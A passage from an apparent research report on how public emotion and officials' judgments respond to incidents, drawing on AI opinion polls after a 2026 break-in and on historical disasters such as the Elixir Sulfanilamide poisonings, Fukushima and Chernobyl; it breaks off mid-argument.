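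Concern about AI also divided along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). If people had only been reacting to the same frightening news, their views might have moved in the same direction. They may instead have been following politicians they trust. President Trump, for example, had opposed slowing down AI development, arguing that China would gain an advantage. But YouGov's comparison of liberals and conservatives spans three years, so most of the divergence could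 have happened long before the break-in.

A poll already under way when the news broke would have provided better evidence, because people interviewed the day before and the day after would have differed mainly in what they had heard. Asking people whether they knew about the break-in would also have helped a little, although those who follow such news probably differ from others in many ways.

### Questions about fear, but not anger

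Most of these polls let people say they were afraid but not that they were angry. In April, YouGov asked Americans to choose every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. The options included "cautious" (chosen by 54%), "concerned" (47%), "skeptical" (38%), "scared" (23%), "overwhelmed" (14%) and several more positive words, but not "angry". Navigator asked whether people were more anxious or more hopeful. CNN offered "fearful and concerned" as one answer and "hopeful and excited" as another, so anyone angry with the AI companies would presumably have chosen the first and counted as fearful.

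In Gallup's survey of young people, anger about AI was about three-quarters as common as anxiety, but only anger had grown since the previous year. If Gallup had asked only about anxiety, it would have found no change in young people's negative feelings about AI.

Anxiety and anger also go together, as the earlier studies found. Among people who never used AI, 60% were anxious and 59% were angry, compared with 28% and 18% of daily users. Daily users' anger was about the same as the year before, so most of the increase in anger must have come from people who use AI less often.

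Some poll questions touched on blame but did not measure anger. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In Quinnipiac's, 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. In CNN's, 85% of Democrats, 67% of Independents and 63% of Republicans said the federal government had not done enough to regulate AI's development. People with these views had reason to be angry, but they may not have been.

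Two people interviewed by the Associated Press illustrate the difference between fear and anger. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, feared losing his job to self-driving trucks and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, was frustrated with the president for opposing regulation and letting companies do what they wanted. Theusch described something beyond his control, which is how the theory says frightened people see events, while Stewart had someone to blame. Yet both could give the same answer to a survey question about whether AI is developing too fast.

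The policy questions were lopsided as well. Pollsters asked mainly about precautions:

- 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development (Quinnipiac).
- 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% a bad thing (Reuters/Ipsos).
- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred slowing down (Quinnipiac).

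These answers suggest broad support for caution, with more people favouring a slowdown than a halt. They can't be used to test the prediction that angry people want punishment. That would require asking about fines, prosecutions or compensation and comparing the answers of angry and frightened people.

### Who is anxious and who wants rules

Anxiety about AI and support for regulation did not closely match across the groups Navigator Research surveyed, which is evidence against anxiety driving that support. Among frequent AI users, 26% were more anxious than hopeful, compared with 40% of all respondents and 58% of people who rarely or never used AI. But 62% of frequent users wanted more regulation, only slightly below the overall 66%. Even among people who said they loved the technology, 57% wanted more regulation.

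The Annenberg survey found a stronger connection with people's overall view of AI. Among those with a very negative view, 83% said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those with a very positive view. The second figure is rough because only 84 people were in that group. Still, a substantial minority of them wanted the government to do more, and fear seems an unlikely reason.

The broadest evidence on who wants rules comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, seven months before the break-in, they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation was high in all seven countries, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in India and South Africa.

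People who saw AI as a risk were more likely to support regulation. So were older people, those with more education or higher incomes, and those who answered three factual questions about AI correctly. Gender, occupation, political ideology and trust in government made no significant difference.

Support for regulation and anxiety about AI followed different demographic patterns. In Navigator's poll, American women were more anxious about AI than men (45% against 34%), much as women had reported higher risk estimates than men in the 2003 study of terrorism. But women in the seven countries were no more likely than men to support regulation. Young people were more concerned about AI than the over-60s in the Associated Press poll, while support for regulation rose with age. The comparison is loose because the surveys asked different questions in different places, but it suggests that polls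 of who is worried don't reliably predict who will support a law.

Lundgren and Tallberg also tested what kind of regulation people preferred by showing them pairs of invented proposals and asking them to choose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to protect people's safety or promote innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People chose proposals aimed at safety about 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. They also preferred governments to technology firms and international rules to national ones, but those gaps were roughly a quarter as large.

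The preference for safety was stronger among people who thought AI's consequences were unpredictable. That fits the theory's link between uncertainty, fear and precaution. But the survey measured people's beliefs, not their feelings, and someone who can't foresee a technology's effects can reasonably put safety first without being afraid. Stressing uncertainty also didn't reliably make people more anxious in Rebasso's experiments.

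The results also varied between countries, so American polls are a limited guide to opinion elsewhere. In China the preference for safety was too small to be statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. Almost all the polls after the break-in surveyed only Americans.

Within the seven countries, people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured government rules over industry rules more strongly than everyone else, but put less weight on safety relative to innovation.

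## Do policymakers react to incidents as the public does?

The polls taken after the break-in at Hugging Face show what the public thought, but officials write the rules. After an AI incident, officials may become afraid or angry themselves, or they may stay calm and respond to voters who are. A frightened minister will think the risk has grown, while one who is only following voters may introduce a bill despite privately thinking the risk is small.

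When researchers have given officials and ordinary citizens the same problems, the officials have mostly made the same errors, and expertise has done little to prevent them. But few of those experiments involved fear or anger, and none appears to have measured officials' risk judgments after an AI incident.

### Angry officials

Lerner extended her research on terrorism to military and national security experts, as Shankar Vedantam described to NPR (2015). The experts saw a picture of an Islamic State fighter standing beside the American journalist James Foley just before Foley's beheading. Civilians saw pictures of Arabs celebrating the September 11 attacks. Both groups became angry and then thought about issues in simpler terms.

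This is the most direct evidence that emotion affects experts' thinking as it does the public's, but it is limited. Vedantam gave no sample sizes. The two groups saw different pictures, so the results can't show whether experts reacted more or less strongly than civilians. He reported how complex people's thinking was, not how large they judged a risk to be. In a document for the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, Lerner listed how anger biases military decisions, and how to prevent that bias, among the questions researchers still needed to answer.

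Lerner had also planned to compare angry leaders with angry members of the public. According to the grant record on Grantome, the leaders would come from governments, armed forces, charities and companies, and some experiments would use real money. She predicted that angry people would focus so much on winning individual conflicts that they would fail at their larger goals. The main findings listed at the end of the project concern stress, sadness and gratitude instead. One relevant finding is that leaders had lower levels of a stress hormone and reported less anxiety than other people, which the researchers attributed to a greater sense of control.

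In the appraisal-tendency framework, people who feel in control give lower risk estimates, so leaders should be less alarmed than the public by the same event. This may not hold for an incident in a leader's own area of responsibility, since the incident may show that the leader was not in control.

### The same problems for politicians and citizens

Most other comparisons of officials and the public test how people handle risk when calm. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017), Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision problems to sitting members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and to representative samples of citizens in those countries.

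One was the disease problem that Lerner and Keltner had used, in which people choose between saving some lives for certain and gambling on saving all of them. The researchers described the options to some people as lives saved and to others as deaths. The two descriptions are equivalent, so a consistent person would make the same choice either way. In another problem, a government loan programme had returned less money than expected, and officials wanted a further $100 million to recover the loss. The supporting materials for the paper give these results:

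| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Took the gamble when the options described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
| Took the gamble when the options described deaths | 80% | 71% |
| Voted to extend the loan programme | 84% | 71% |

The wording shifted politicians' answers by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, which is effectively the same. But only 154 politicians answered the disease problem, too few to detect a modest difference between the groups.

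The loan result is clearer because 382 politicians and 4,415 citizens took part. Sheffer and colleagues interpret it as a stronger tendency among politicians to keep investing in something because they have already spent money on it. But that tendency should have made people keener to continue after a larger loss, and they were not. Politicians were slightly less likely to vote for the extension after a loss of $200 million (81%) than after one of $50 million (86%). Some of the gap between the groups could reflect politicians' greater confidence in government programmes.

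### Whether expertise helps

The evidence on officials who handle risk for a living is no more reassuring than the evidence on legislators, who are generalists. *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making* compared intelligence agents with college students and other adults on 30 risky choices, each described in terms of gains or losses. The wording affected the agents more than it did the students, and the agents were also more confident in their decisions. The researchers linked this to experience, which leads people to rely more on intuition.

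A national survey of American county emergency managers, who prepare for floods and other disasters, found similar biases (Roberts and Wernstedt, 2018, *Decision Biases and Heuristics Among Emergency Managers*). According to Great Basin Fire Science's *Decision biases and heuristics among emergency managers*, the managers showed these biases even in decisions within their own expertise. Two of the biases would matter a lot after an AI incident. One is outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the person knew at the time. The other is attribution bias, a tendency to misjudge why people acted as they did. An investigator with both biases could easily conclude that a hospital had been reckless to buy a triage program that later failed, even if every test had gone well. The managers' beliefs about what neighbouring counties were doing also affected their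 choices, so one authority's reaction to an incident might spread to others that have no new evidence.

Information seems to help officials form more accurate beliefs. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* tested what legislators knew about the cost of policy proposals. Their beliefs were inaccurate and biased, much like the public's, but became more accurate when they received expert research. Beliefs about costs are probably easier to correct than beliefs about a frightening event, because the cost questions have known answers.

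Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist, pooled 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on the public and on officials such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. Officials and the public reacted significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons (12%), after he corrected for the large number of tests. In *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, Guntermann and Lenz (2022) removed comparisons that did not really test political decisions and combined similar ones, which raised the share of significant differences to 23%.

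More seriously, they found that most of the experiments had no detectable effect on either group, and two groups that both ignore a message will look alike. Only 28 of the effects on the public were statistically significant, and officials reacted differently in 12 of those cases (43%). Of the 30 significant effects on officials, the public reacted differently in 19 (63%). These shares are probably too high, because selecting experiments in which one group reacted makes a gap between the groups more likely. Even so, Kertzer's result is weaker evidence than it appears that officials and the public would react alike to an AI incident, which could affect people far more than a paragraph in a survey.

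### Following voters and the news

Officials who are not afraid or angry about an incident may still act because voters are, but they must first form an idea of what voters think. *Revisiting elite perceptions as mediator of elite responsiveness to public opinion* (Walgrave, Soroka and colleagues, 2022) examines the role of politicians' perceptions in connecting what the public wants with what politicians do.

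Officials often misjudge public opinion. The political scientist Alexander Furnas found that government officials, lobbyists and media figures all assume the public agrees with them more than it does, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024). An official frightened by an AI incident may therefore overestimate the public's fear, and one who is unmoved may underestimate it. This makes it hard, even for the officials themselves, to tell whether they are following voters or their own feelings.

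There is good evidence that news coverage affects what governments do after a disaster. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied the American government's response to about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when other big news, such as the Olympic Games, crowded a disaster out of news bulletins. The Olympics have nothing to do with how much help the victims need, so the coverage must have made a difference. But it could have done so by arousing the emotions of voters or officials, or just by informing either group.

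Voters also give officials a reason to act after a disaster instead of before it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness. Yet they estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. If voters respond to AI incidents the same way, a politician would gain little from funding safety tests that prevent a failure nobody hears about.

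To measure the effect of publicity directly, Sheffer and colleagues told some participants in the loan problem that an election was a month away and reporters were asking how they would vote. Of the politicians told this, 81% supported the extension, compared with 86% of those who read nothing about an election. The difference was small enough to be due to chance. Hypothetical reporters are easier to ignore than real ones, and a loan programme is unlikely to make voters afraid or angry, so this doesn't show that politicians can withstand public pressure after an AI incident.

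### Competing to explain the event

Officials also try to influence how the public reacts, which the crisis researchers Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell call crisis exploitation. They argue that a crisis threatens both office-holders and the policies they defend. Office-holders and their opponents therefore compete to shape the public's view of how serious the event was, what caused it, who was responsible and what should change. The researchers developed the idea from 15 such contests.

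The Madrid train bombings of March 2004, three days before a general election, show how much can depend on who is blamed for an attack. The Spanish government blamed ETA, a Basque separatist group it had taken a hard line against. If Islamist terrorists were responsible, voters might connect the attack with the government's unpopular support for the Iraq war. As evidence pointing to Islamists emerged, opponents accused the government of misleading the public, and it lost the election.

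After an AI incident, politicians would probably argue over whether anyone could have foreseen the failure. With the insurer's chatbot, a health minister would prefer the journalist's story about a fault that no known test would have caught. The opposition would prefer the pharmacist's emails and would ask why no regulator had checked the chatbot. Rebasso found that naming someone responsible makes readers angrier, so the politicians who win this argument can affect whether people feel mostly fear or mostly anger. Opposition parties have more to gain from anger, which fits Algan and colleagues' finding that politicians' posts become angrier when their party loses power.

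Public emotion is therefore partly a product of politics, and a poll taken after an incident may measure how well each side has made its case. But the idea of crisis exploitation comes from events that had already become political crises, so it can't be used to estimate how often an AI incident would set off such a contest. Most AI incidents probably get little political attention.

### Stories sent to state legislators

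*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what gets legislators' attention on AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, political scientists at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States.

Each office received one of six messages at random. Some told a story, some gave factual information about AI with a fact sheet, and the rest only introduced the organisation. The messages also emphasised either the ethical side of AI or economic and technological competition. One story was about a real AI incident, the arrest of Robert Williams, an innocent man whom police had misidentified using facial recognition. Another was about competition between the United States and China.

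The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone clicked a link to the story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI policy. Compared with the plain introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The two were about equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had engaged with the plain introduction, about 13 would have engaged with a story.

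*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports that the ethical messages worked as well as the economic ones for both parties. Legislatures with more staff and resources responded more, and so did those in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

Engagement with a message doesn't show how a legislator judges the risk. A legislator might open the story about Williams out of curiosity, or because it seemed relevant to a policing bill, without concluding that facial recognition was dangerous. In many offices, an assistant may have clicked instead. Schiff and Schiff write that stories appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly, but the experiment did not test what anyone had learned. It also did not measure emotions, so the story may have drawn attention because it was vivid, or because it made people angry or afraid. The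 results do show that an account of one person's wrongful arrest can compete with expert information for officials' attention, even on a technical subject.

### What officials think of AI

The same team followed up the emails with a survey, reported in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026). Starting in December 2021, they invited 7,355 state legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded. The respondents roughly resembled state legislators as a whole, with slightly more Republicans, but because only about 2% responded, they were probably unusually interested in AI.

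The researchers found broad support for AI policy in both parties, even for fairly controversial regulation. From the survey and case studies of laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois, they concluded that cooperation was easier while neither party had a settled position on AI, and harder once people connected AI with subjects on which the parties already disagreed and as lobbying became more organised. An AI incident could speed this up by linking AI to a particular subject. A wrongful arrest, for instance, turns a discussion about software into one about policing, where Democrats and Republicans have long-standing positions.

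Local US officials' views on AI changed sharply between spring 2022 and spring 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in the first year and 504 in the second.

| View among local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
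| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

The 18-point rise in support for regulation is not due to chance, because the margin of error for a change is about 6 points with samples of this size. The release of ChatGPT was a product launch, not an AI incident, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that other events at the time could have contributed. Still, the rise suggests that officials can change their minds about AI without a disaster. The public also became more concerned about AI over this period, and the survey can't show whether local officials were following their voters or reacting to the same news.

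The survey also distinguishes clearly between risk judgments and policy preferences. Democratic and Republican officials expected mostly the same harms from AI, and majorities of all respondents expected more surveillance (83%), misinformation (69%) and political polarisation (59%). But Democrats supported a wider range of government policies. If this pattern holds after an incident, officials who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about the response.

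Fifty-two percent of the officials said they did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did. Officials who lack information would seem more likely to rely on a striking incident, though the survey did not test this. A lack of information may also explain why legislators in states with no AI laws were the most responsive to Schiff and Schiff's emails.

Both surveys took place well before the incidents of 2026, so they show what officials thought before any AI failure had become a major national story.

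### Incidents in federal documents

If AI incidents strongly affected officials, officials should mention them in the documents they write. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, examined 63 AI strategy documents, published between 2016 and 2020, that the US federal government had selected as important. He read about 2,300 pages and recorded each paragraph that cited an event as a reason to pay attention to AI.

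The 63 documents rarely mentioned incidents. Only 10 mentioned a scandal, disaster or protest, while 40 mentioned other kinds of events, such as technical advances, AI victories in games, adoption by industry, or military competition. These other events made up nearly 96% of those mentioned. Biased facial recognition, wrongful arrests, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes had received a lot of news coverage, but few of them appeared in the documents.

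The 96% figure calls for some caution. Schiff worked alone, so nobody compared his classifications with a second reader's. He also defined focusing events, the sudden and harmful events that draw attention to a problem, more loosely than researchers usually do, which let in more harmless events. He found few expert warnings too, and counted them with the other events rather than with the scandals and disasters.

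Officials may also react more emotionally than their agencies' documents show. Schiff suggests that incidents could have influenced legislators or the public without agencies mentioning them. A strategy document goes through many drafts, and its writers have good reason to justify a policy with economic figures instead of a story about one man's arrest. The state legislators who opened that story faced no such pressure, so both findings could be true of the same government.

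## What happened to policy after disasters in other fields?

Incidents rarely appeared in the federal government's early AI strategies, but in other fields governments have often rewritten rules within months of a disaster. Political scientists have spent four decades studying when this happens. Many disasters lead to no change in policy, and when policy does change, governments have usually adopted something that officials or campaigners had already prepared. Almost every account of these events mentions public fear or anger, but researchers measured either emotion in only a few cases.

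### Focusing events and policy windows

The American political scientist John Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his theory. Kingdon described three streams in government, which he called problems, policies and politics. Problems compete for officials' attention, policies are solutions that experts have worked out, and politics means which party holds power, what interest groups want and what he called the national mood. When someone joins all three, a policy window opens, a short period in which a previously blocked policy can pass. People who join the streams, known as policy entrepreneurs, may be campaigners, officials or legislators, and some hold on to a favoured solution for years while they wait for a problem that fits it.

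A disaster mostly affects the problem stream. Statistics and evaluations also reveal problems, but Kingdon thought those problems often get little attention until they get a push from something like a crisis, a powerful symbol or an official's personal experience.

Kingdon used "national mood" to mean what elected officials think the public wants. Furnas found that officials often misjudge what the public wants, so a policy window can open because politicians believe voters are frightened, whether or not they are.

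In 1997, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defined a "potential focusing event" precisely enough to study. By his definition, such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm, or suggests that harm could follow, in a particular place or community. The public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will get.

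The break-in at Hugging Face fits this definition reasonably well, since it was sudden, unusual and suggested worse to come. Biased hiring software does not, because its harm builds up gradually and shows mainly in statistics. DeLeo and colleagues concluded that COVID-19 also did not fit. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and the record of debates in Congress from 1995 to 2020. The pandemic had a huge effect on both, but it was neither sudden nor a surprise to experts, and it had not yet led to lessons that officials could apply to similar threats. This kind of research measures attention rather than emotion.

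### Why many disasters change nothing

Public attention fades quickly. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a newly discovered problem, then loses interest as the costs of solving it become clear. Research cited by DeLeo and colleagues suggests that a single event seldom creates an opportunity for policy change. Change is more likely when a community has experienced several similar events or has seen its neighbours experience them.

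Conflict can also block change while attention is high. School shootings in the United States dominate the news but don't often change policy, partly because each side keeps promoting its own explanation and remedy. In less contested fields, a small group may control both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes these arrangements, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called policy monopolies. Policy can then stay the same for long periods until the monopoly breaks down.

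The usual response to natural disasters is to rebuild. *Symbolic, Cognitive, and Structural Obstacles to Formulating Disaster Policy* (2015) argues that the way Americans talk and think about these disasters, along with the structure of their political institutions, favours development in hazardous places over restraint.

In the contests over blame that follow a crisis, officials can also present a sudden event as bad luck that nobody could have foreseen.

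People can easily overestimate how often disasters lead to new rules. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the link between tragedies and new regulation a "commonplace assertion" among scholars. In *Recalibrating risk*, the concluding chapter of their book *Policy Shock*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy produced little regulatory change in the United States, while the country's acid rain programme, part of the Clean Air Act of 1990, followed no crisis.

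*Policy Shock* covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes in the United States, Europe and Japan. Its editors wanted to know how regulation changes after such events, so they mostly chose cases in which it did change. These cases can't show how often disasters lead to change. Even if all of the last ten safety laws had followed accidents, hundreds of other accidents might have led to no law.

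The link between crises and legislation is disputed even in finance, where it seems obvious. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major American laws, from the Federal Reserve Act of 1913 to the CARES Act of 2020, and finds no general pattern of legislation responding to crises. It attributes the laws to unpredictable events and to policy entrepreneurs whose proposals changed substantially in Congress.

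### Change without learning

A new law does not show that anyone learned from a disaster. DeLeo and colleagues note that many of these laws just put more money into existing programmes without asking whether the programmes work. Birkland sorts official responses into five patterns in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?*

| Investigation | Policy change | Birkland's example |
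|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Abrupt | The USA Patriot Act, passed soon after 11 September 2001 |
| Incomplete, stating the obvious or protecting officials | Not based on any real lesson | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| Carried through | Unrelated to what the investigators recommended | The Department of Homeland Security, created two days before the commission on the attacks |
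| Thorough | None | Some aviation safety investigations |
| Thorough | Based on the findings | The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, after which NASA inspected heat shields more closely |

Only the last pattern is full policy learning in Birkland's sense. He calls reports of the first three kinds "fantasy learning documents" because their purpose is mainly rhetorical. People also use disasters to promote long-standing goals. His example is Vice President Dick Cheney, who used the 2001 attacks to press for invading Iraq, which had nothing to do with them.

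Birkland's test concerns how officials reached a decision, but judging a rule also requires looking at its results, since a hasty law may turn out well and careful investigators can draw the wrong conclusion. Birkland (2009) asks whether policymakers learned the "correct" lessons from the attacks and from Katrina.

### The Elixir Sulfanilamide poisonings

By the 1930s the American food and drug law of 1906 was widely considered obsolete. The Senate held hearings on replacements in 1933, 1934 and 1935, but no replacement passed. Ballentine writes in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) that by 1937 most of the arguments had been settled and the bill had stalled in Congress.

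In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its toxicity, and the law did not require it to. *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) reports 105 deaths. Many of the victims were children with sore throats.

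The American Medical Association's laboratory soon identified the poison, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out almost all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the remaining bottles. They and local officials recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the label had said "solution", the agency would have had no legal power to act.

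Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, was already campaigning for a stronger law and used this absurdity to make his case. The American Council on Science and Health reports that mothers of victims wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt and that women's organisations rallied behind the bill. Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the poisonings.

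The disaster sped up an existing bill, and according to FDA's *Part II*, the public outcry also reshaped the bill's drug provisions. A new section required manufacturers to show that a drug was safe before they sold it.

Ballentine credits that section with sparing the United States the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused thousands of severe birth defects, mostly in other countries, around 1960. Ballentine worked for the FDA, but the claim is plausible, because an FDA reviewer used the agency's power over new drugs to withhold approval of thalidomide. That disaster helped another pending bill through Congress in 1962. The effect of the 1937 poisonings alone is less clear. Most of the arguments had been settled, so Congress might soon have passed some kind of law anyway, though perhaps without the section on new drugs.

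One mother told Roosevelt of her daughter's screams and begged him to stop such sales. Her letter shows grief and a wish to protect others. People could also have been angry at the company's owner, who denied any responsibility. But nobody measured what other Americans felt, or whether members of Congress were responding to emotion or to Campbell's demonstration that the law didn't work.

### Dog attacks and the Dangerous Dogs Act

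In May 1991 a pit bull terrier mauled six-year-old Rukhsana Khan in Bradford, England. Newspapers had been reporting other attacks, and the home secretary, Kenneth Baker, soon promised a new law. The House of Commons took the bill through all its stages in a single day in June, and it became law on 25 July.

The Dangerous Dogs Act banned the breeding and sale of pit bulls and three other types of fighting dog. People who already owned one could keep it only under strict conditions, such as having it neutered and muzzling it in public. The Act also made it a crime to let a dog of any breed get dangerously out of control in a public place.

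Campaigners were already calling for a national register of dogs, which members of parliament had narrowly rejected in 1990. The government instead banned particular types, and defined them by appearance because pit bulls had no recognised pedigree in Britain. Owners and prosecutors then argued in court over which dogs the ban covered. At first, courts had to order the destruction of any illegally kept dog of a banned type, but Parliament gave them more discretion in 1997.

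Little evidence suggests that the Act made people safer. Tulloch and colleagues (2021) found in English hospital records that admissions for dog bites rose from about 6 per 100,000 people in 1998 to 15 in 2018. This does not prove that the law failed, because the number of dogs and hospitals' admission practices may have changed, and there was no similar country without the law for comparison. The government added a fifth banned type, the XL bully, at the end of 2023, evidently because it thought the list was too short.

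British commentators often cite the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 as a typical product of panic. The evidence for panic is how quickly the Act was passed and the tone of the headlines. This shows that politicians felt under pressure, but not whether parents were afraid, whether the public was angry at irresponsible owners, or whether Kenneth Baker, the Home Secretary, shared either feeling.

### The attacks of 11 September

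After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush signed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, on 26 October 2001. On 19 November he signed a law that made the federal government responsible for screening airline passengers and their luggage. Officials had sought some of the Patriot Act's powers for years, so they had proposals ready even though, in Birkland's view, nobody had analysed what the attacks revealed about the old rules.

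Lerner and colleagues did measure emotion in this case, in a national experiment, but they did not ask about airport security, so their results can't explain the laws on surveillance and screening.

Fear may also have caused deaths by changing how people travelled. In *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2006) compared US road deaths after the September 11 attacks with the pattern of the previous five years. Americans flew less and drove more, and road deaths stayed above the expected level for about a year. He estimated that about 1,500 people died on the roads because they were trying to avoid the risk of flying, roughly six times the number of passengers and crew who died on the four hijacked planes.

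Gigerenzer inferred fear from travel figures and did not ask drivers why they were driving. Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)*, found that the increase in fatal accidents was concentrated in the Northeast, the region closest to the attacks, where impaired driving had also increased. They attributed the deaths to stress rather than to a switch from planes to cars. Both explanations involve emotion, but better information about the risks of driving might have saved some people if they were avoiding planes, and would have done little if they were drinking because they were distressed.

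Some of the harm came from the new rules rather than from fear, since queues could put off passengers who were not frightened. *The Impact of Post-9/11 Airport Security Measures on the Demand for Air Travel* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2007) used differences in when airports introduced baggage screening to measure its effect. It found that screening reduced the number of passengers by about 6%, and estimated that the resulting switch to driving probably caused more than 100 road deaths.

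### Fukushima and the closure of reactors

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the cores of three reactors melted. *Climate policies after Fukushima* compares how three countries with ambitious climate targets reacted. Japan and Germany made major changes of direction, while the United Kingdom changed essentially nothing.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany shut its oldest reactors within days, and in June its parliament voted to close the rest by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023. The vote revived an earlier policy. In 2002, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the life of the reactors only a few months before the accident. Germany also had a large anti-nuclear movement and a strong Green party.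 In Britain, debate after the accident was muted.

Japan took its reactors offline one after another for inspection, and by May 2012 none was running. It created a new regulator that year and restarted only a few reactors over the following decade.

Germany's leaders were arguably responding to politics rather than to a new estimate of the danger, since the Fukushima accident revealed little about German reactors, which were not exposed to tsunamis. Arnhold, a researcher at Sciences Po, interviewed people involved and traced how decisions were made in Germany and France. In both countries, political leaders refused to leave the decision to a technical risk assessment and reasserted their own responsibility for it. But France kept most of its reactors, so this attitude alone cannot explain the German closures.

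Fukushima also provides some of the best evidence on public feeling. Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2015), in *How Natural Disasters Can Affect Environmental Concerns, Risk Aversion, and Even Politics*, used annual surveys that were already following the same people when the accident happened. Germans became more concerned about the environment, more of them described themselves as very averse to risk, and support for the Greens grew. In Britain and Switzerland, support for the Greens rose only among people living near reactors. After the German government decided to close reactors, concern fell again, especially among people living near the oldest plants. The surveys did not separate fear from anger, but they suggest that public worry responds to government action as well as to the disaster itself.

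In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that the closures cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Germany replaced the lost electricity mainly with coal power and imports, and most of the cost came from deaths caused by air pollution. They concluded that the phase-out could seem worthwhile only to policymakers who greatly overestimated the risk or cost of an accident.

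In Japan, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) estimated that higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, causing at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 cities between 2011 and 2014. Both studies compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened if the reactors had kept running, so their totals depend on the assumptions behind that estimate. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, because it is well established that coal smoke and cold homes kill people.

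### Chernobyl and the nuclear conventions

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later and Sweden demanded an explanation. In September, governments adopted two binding conventions at the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them, and the other sets out how countries will help one another after an accident.

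The IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects shortly before the disaster, so negotiators had texts to work from. The Soviet Union was already a member of the agency. The failure was also easy to understand, because radiation had crossed borders and one government had not warned its neighbours.

The conventions cover what happens after an accident, not how safely countries run their reactors. Governments agreed a convention on nuclear safety only in 1994. The effect of the earlier conventions is hard to measure because serious nuclear accidents are rare.

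Comparing Chernobyl with other events helps to show which of its features mattered:

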